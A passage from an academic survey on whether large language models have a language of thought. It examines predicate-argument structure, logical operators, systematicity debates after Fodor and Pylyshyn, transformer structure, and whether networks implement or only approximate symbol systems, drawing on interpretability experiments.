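Predicate–argument structure is hard to find. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues require a representation of the fact that John smokes to have one part for John and another for smoking, so a single node for the whole fact would not qualify. The closest evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, who read facts such as "Carol lives in Italy" from a model's activations in English and Spanish. The tags they found show only that Carol and Italy belong together. Feng and colleagues supplied the relation "lives in" themselves, knowing that the stories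 related people to countries in no other way. If Carol lives in Italy but was born in Peru, both countries should have Carol's tag, and the tag wouldn't show which country she lives in. A model that answers questions about Carol correctly must distinguish the two facts in some other way, and that mechanism may contain its predicates.

Inferential promiscuity means that a system can use a representation in many inferences, automatically and without the help of a spoken language. Models can chain facts before they write anything. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with those for California, Claude 3.5 Haiku named Sacramento instead of Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Llama 3.1 70B, the same attention heads carry such intermediate answers in five languages. However, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues mainly have in mind inferences that depend on logical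 form, such as concluding B from "A or B" and "not A". This inference requires something that works like *or* and *not* but no knowledge of A or B, whereas finding the capital of Texas depends on knowing about Texas.

### Looking for *not* and *or*

An operator such as *not* does the same thing to every claim it applies to, but a feature that responds to negative words need not. Boleda cites a neuron that responds to negation and appears in several separately trained copies of the same model. The neuron may help carry out negation, or it may only detect negative words in the text.

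Adding a fixed vector for *not* wouldn't be enough either. Suppose a model gives *snow is white* a truth score of 1 and *snow is black* a score of −1. Negation should reverse both signs. Adding −2 correctly changes the first score to −1, but it changes the second to −3 instead of 1, so the model would treat *snow is not black* as false. Multiplying by −1 gives the right score in both cases. An experimenter who adds a "negation direction" and sees true claims become false should therefore also check that false claims become true.

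In ordinary language, *not* doesn't always work as logical negation. As Boleda points out, *not unhappy* doesn't mean *happy*. A model could therefore have a logical operator for negation and also treat the English word *not* more loosely.

*Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more direct search for operators. A Llama 3 model reads examples of objects labelled true or false by a hidden rule, such as "blue or a circle", then labels a new object and states the rule. To test whether a single representation of the rule produces both the label and the statement, the researchers copied activations between an ordinary run and one with distorted example labels. For the rules "not a circle" and "blue or a circle", some of these patches changed the model's label, but none changed both the label and the stated rule.

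Two further experiments suggested that the model makes up a rule after answering. When the researchers kept the same examples but asked about a different object with the same correct label, the stated rule changed about 80% of the time. When they replaced the model's label with the opposite one, the stated rule changed about 90% of the time.

These results are weak evidence against internal operators. A replaced label becomes part of the text, so a perfectly logical reasoner would also revise its rule to fit the new label. The researchers ran the patching experiment only once per rule, on a small model, and they had found that small models did poorly on this combined task. A model could also use *or* to label objects without being able to report that it did, just as people who learn artificial grammars often can't state the rules they follow.

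The same paper plans a better test, for which it gives no results. The rule is "yellow or a circle, but not both". A model might treat this as a single operation, or it might build it from simpler ones:

(yellow or circle) and not (yellow and circle).

A yellow circle is labelled false because it satisfies both brackets, while a yellow square is labelled true because it satisfies only the first. If the model computes the second bracket separately, copying that value from a run on the yellow square into a run on the yellow circle should change the label to true. If the model has only the single operation, there is no such value to copy. Using the same subspace on a French version of the task would then test whether the two languages share the operator.

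The evidence is better for rules that use variables. *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* reports that Yukang Yang and others found mechanisms that convert items into abstract variables, work out a rule relating these variables and apply it to a new case. Such a rule would let a model treat new items as it treated old ones, but it doesn't by itself provide the logical operators *not* and *or*.

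### Signs of a language or the language itself?

McGrath, Russin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Properties of LoTs* that a model having all six properties could mean two different things. The properties might be signs of a language of thought, which would require some underlying mechanism that produces them. A model without that mechanism would then have no language of thought, even if it had all six properties. Alternatively, having the properties might be all there is to having a language of thought, in which case a network could qualify even if its internal representations were only vectors.

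Quilty-Dunn and colleagues sometimes treat neural networks as rivals to a language of thought and sometimes as possible implementations of one. McGrath and colleagues think they need to choose. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also don't say what mechanism makes the properties of a language of thought occur together. Some of the clustering is unavoidable, because predicate–argument structure already requires discrete constituents and role-filler independence. Finding these three together is therefore weaker evidence for a common cause than finding three independent properties together would be.

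Defining a language of thought by its properties is more practical for research on language models, since researchers can't look for a mechanism that no one has described. This definition also makes having a language of thought a matter of degree. A multilingual model could, for example, be very language-like in the content of its features but much less so in its logic.

### Near-symbols

Boleda considers a process in a language model near-symbolic if a small part of the network has a causal role in encoding or processing a single linguistic construct. One example comes from an older translation network, which normally translated *the interested parties* into Spanish as *las partes interesadas*. When researchers changed the activation of one neuron, the network wrote *los partidos interesados*. The new noun means political parties here, but the phrase was still grammatical because the article,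 noun and adjective all changed from feminine to masculine.

This definition doesn't require composition, since a separate unit for every whole sentence could also meet it. Boleda admits that the definition is fuzzy, and quotes a reviewer's objection that nobody has shown these local mechanisms to be part of a larger symbolic system with general rules and logical inference. Boleda replies that there has been little research on this, but that some components seem to be reusable. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, uses the same circuitry for addition in very different contexts.

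Other findings fit the comparison with symbols less well. In one analysis of GPT-2 small, about 90% of attention heads responded to several unrelated things. When researchers disabled some of the heads that identify an indirect object, other heads partly took over. Boleda doesn't expect language models to become fully symbolic and doesn't think they should, because language itself isn't fully symbolic.

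### Composing without classical symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a connectionist model either fails to explain systematicity or explains it only by implementing a symbol system. A counterexample would have to be a network that combines its representations systematically without having classical constituents. Millière and Buckner describe recent work that might support this possibility. In one experiment, transformers trained on artificial data learned to bind variables to values by using their activation space as an addressable memory. In another, researchers identified which attention heads pass on the positions of items and which retrieve the arguments of a function.

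Someone who believes that thought operates on symbols could welcome these results. Ordinary computers also store a value at an address and retrieve it later, whatever the value is, so a network that learns to do this may have learned to implement a classical machine. Millière and Buckner leave this question open.

Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, locates the symbols in the language a network learns from and writes in, rather than in the network itself. He argues that only AI systems with extensive training on natural language reason well across many subjects, and he attributes this to language being extremely compact. All of *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, while 30 seconds of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5. For a multilingual model, this view would almost reverse Anthropic's suggestion, since a model that reasons in French would be using French as its medium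 of thought. But models can also combine facts before they write anything, so combination can't happen only in written language.

### How systematic do networks have to be?

Some researchers think the search for a non-classical explanation is premature because networks still aren't systematic enough. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) base this claim on a close examination of a well-known success, a transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained in 2023 on 100,000 small puzzles. Each puzzle has its own miniature language, in which nonsense words stand for sequences of coloured dots. The network sees a few examples and has to translate new phrases. According to Millière and Buckner, the network matched human accuracy and made mistakes similar to people's.

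Woydt and colleagues found that the test puzzles were less novel than they seemed. Ignoring which word has which meaning, 179 of 200 used a combination of operations that had already occurred in training. They also ran every test question ten times, and on its three worst puzzles the network answered only 41%, 52% and 54% correctly.

In the hardest of these puzzles, *gazzer* means "three times" and *fep* means "twice". Several examples show what *gazzer* does, but only one contains *fep*. In that example, a colour word followed by *gazzer fep* produces six dots. *Gazzer* alone would produce three, so *fep* must double the result. The network often treated *fep* as "three times" instead. On another puzzle, it grouped the words of a phrase differently for some colours than for most, although a rule for grouping words shouldn't depend on the colour.

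The second kind of error is more damaging to a claim of systematicity, because the structure stayed the same and only the fillers changed. But these are the worst cases from one network built for a single task. They show that its training didn't guarantee systematicity, whereas Woydt and colleagues conclude much more broadly that neural networks in general haven't learned it. Large language models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have occurred together in training, for example by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues give this example in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) to show that such models don't have the piecemeal abilities that Fodor and Pylyshyn expected.

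Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that someone could build a systematic network, so a single example wouldn't refute them, as Woydt and colleagues note. A training method that reliably produces such networks would be a much better reply, so it matters whether Lake and Baroni's method does.

### Is the transformer's format too simple?

Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, argues that transformers can't have the kind of format that human language requires. A list has more structure than a set because it is ordered, and a tree or graph has more structure than a list. Klein assumes that people need at least something like a tree to process language, and argues from transformers' design that they have at most a list.

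The argument begins with attention. Let X be a table with one row for each token, P an operation that reorders the rows, and T a transformer without information about word order. If every position can attend to every other, then

T(PX) = P T(X).

If a model had no information about token positions, reordering its input would only reorder its output, so it would treat *cats eat fish* and *fish eat cats* as the same collection of words. Real models avoid this by adding position information to each token.

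Models that predict the next token have a mask that prevents each position from using later ones. *Fish* is a verb in *To fish, you need a rod* and a noun in *To fish, you are a giant*, but the vector at *fish* is the same in both because the sentences differ only in later words. Klein concludes that such a model can't attach later words to earlier structure, and so probably can't build a tree.

Klein acknowledges a way around this. A later position could hold the whole tree up to that point, although no obvious mechanism would put it there. But perhaps no position has to hold the whole tree. In *Anna thinks that Mary loves John*, the vector at *thinks* could record that Anna is the thinker. The vector at *loves* could record that Mary is the lover and that this clause is the content of *thinks*, and the vector at *John* could record that he is the one loved. These records would all point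 back to earlier words, as the mask requires, and together they would form a tree. Klein explains elsewhere in the paper that programmers build graphs out of simple lookup tables in much the same way.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models do use pointers to earlier words when they match people with the things they love. The test sentences had no clauses inside other clauses, so the experiment doesn't show that models build trees. But it makes it much harder to defend the claim that they have nothing better than a list. Klein's paper illustrates that claim with OpenAI's first GPT model. Klein has archived the paper as an unfinished draft but stands by its general argument.

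Someone who accepts that transformers have only lists could also argue that if lists are enough for a language model, they may be enough for people. Klein rejects this because there is substantial evidence that people use richer formats, and because the brain has little energy to spare and structured formats let it do more with that energy.

### Do people meet the standard?

People don't follow rules perfectly either, although Fodor and Pylyshyn took human systematicity for granted. Griffiths and colleagues note that both people and language models judge the logic of an argument partly by what they already know about its subject. People also struggle with sentences such as *The rat the cat the dog chased bit died*, although English grammar allows them. Linguists usually attribute this to limited memory, and Griffiths and colleagues suggest that some failures of neural networks may have a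 similar explanation. On tasks like Lake and Baroni's, people often use rough strategies instead of the exact rule, and networks trained in this way predict people's answers better than purely symbolic models do.

Even Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, who defend a language of thought, leave open whether all the systems they describe are fully systematic. A published reply, *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, calls their case for a language of thought in human cognition "rather weak".

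So it would be unfair to conclude that a model doesn't compose its thoughts from errors that we would excuse in a person. But we need evidence for the excuse. People do better on deeply nested sentences when they have pen and paper, so memory limits explain their failures. Such limits don't explain why changes in capitalization or spelling can lead a language model to answer a dangerous request, which Griffiths and colleagues give as an example of unsystematic behaviour. Woydt and colleagues would likewise have a stronger case if people did well on the three puzzles where the network did worst.

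### Implementing or approximating

Griffiths and colleagues, who include both McCoy and Pavlick, think that symbols are better for describing the problem a mind has to solve than for describing how the mind solves it. They rely on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the computational level, which covers the problem and its ideal solution, and the algorithmic level, which covers the representations and steps the system actually uses. Logic might be the right account of good reasoning at the computational level, while the brain or a language model uses vectors that only approximate it. Language models learn from text, computer code and mathematics, which all come from symbolic systems, so approximating those systems would help them predict their training data.

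To implement a symbol system, a network has to match it step by step. Let N be one step of the network, S one step of the symbol system, and τ a translation from the network's states to symbolic ones. The network implements the system if

τ(N(h)) = S(τ(h))

for every state h that it should be able to handle. Running the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then applying the symbolic rule. In an approximation, the two sides agree only some of the time, or only the final answers agree. The translation also has to be simple, because a flexible enough one would match almost any network to almost any algorithm.

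A system can implement a rule without perfect accuracy, just as a computer with a faulty memory chip still implements its program. The causes of the errors are more informative. A faulty chip can produce errors whatever the program is about. If a model infers B from "A or B" and "not A" when the sentences are about keys and cars, but fails when they are about unfamiliar or implausible things, its errors depend on content that is irrelevant to the rule.

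That alone wouldn't rule out an exact rule, because the model might have represented the unfamiliar sentences incorrectly before applying it. Researchers could test this by patching in representations of A, B and the operators from runs where the model had represented them correctly. If the errors disappear, the incorrect representations caused them. If the errors persist, the step that draws the conclusion is itself sensitive to content, and the model only approximates the rule.

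Another test is whether errors build up. Suppose a network represents a symbol by the value 1, each step reduces that value by 10%, and later layers detect the symbol only when the value is above 0.5. After six steps the value is 0.53, and after seven it is 0.48, so the symbol is lost. A digital computer avoids this by repeatedly restoring values to their standard levels. If a model's layers do the same, small disturbances should shrink from layer to layer, and the model can apply a rule many times. If the disturbances grow, the model has only an approximation of the rule, which works well on short problems but will fail on long ones.

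The evidence so far suggests something between a language of thought and a collection of memorised answers. McCoy and colleagues could usually change one part of a representation and get the expected answer, yet roles and fillers never fitted the model's vectors completely. Griffiths and colleagues report that the circuit for finding an indirect object can break when the sentence's syntax changes slightly, although models reuse its components in other tasks and languages. This fragility is evidence against a general rule, but memorised answers alone wouldn't explain the reuse.

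Comparing a model's errors in English and French can help show whether it uses the same approximate rule in both. If it does, and it confuses two people in English because their vectors are similar, it should also tend to confuse them in French. If it uses a different approximation for each language, the errors should differ even when it recognises the names equally well in both.

These experiments can rule out an exact symbol system, but not every symbolic explanation. A theorist could add noise to the symbols and make them interfere with each other just as the vectors do. The two accounts would then predict the same errors, and no intervention on the model could distinguish between them. But the theorist would have taken the explanation of those errors from the vectors, which is a reason to prefer the vector account when explaining why the model fails.
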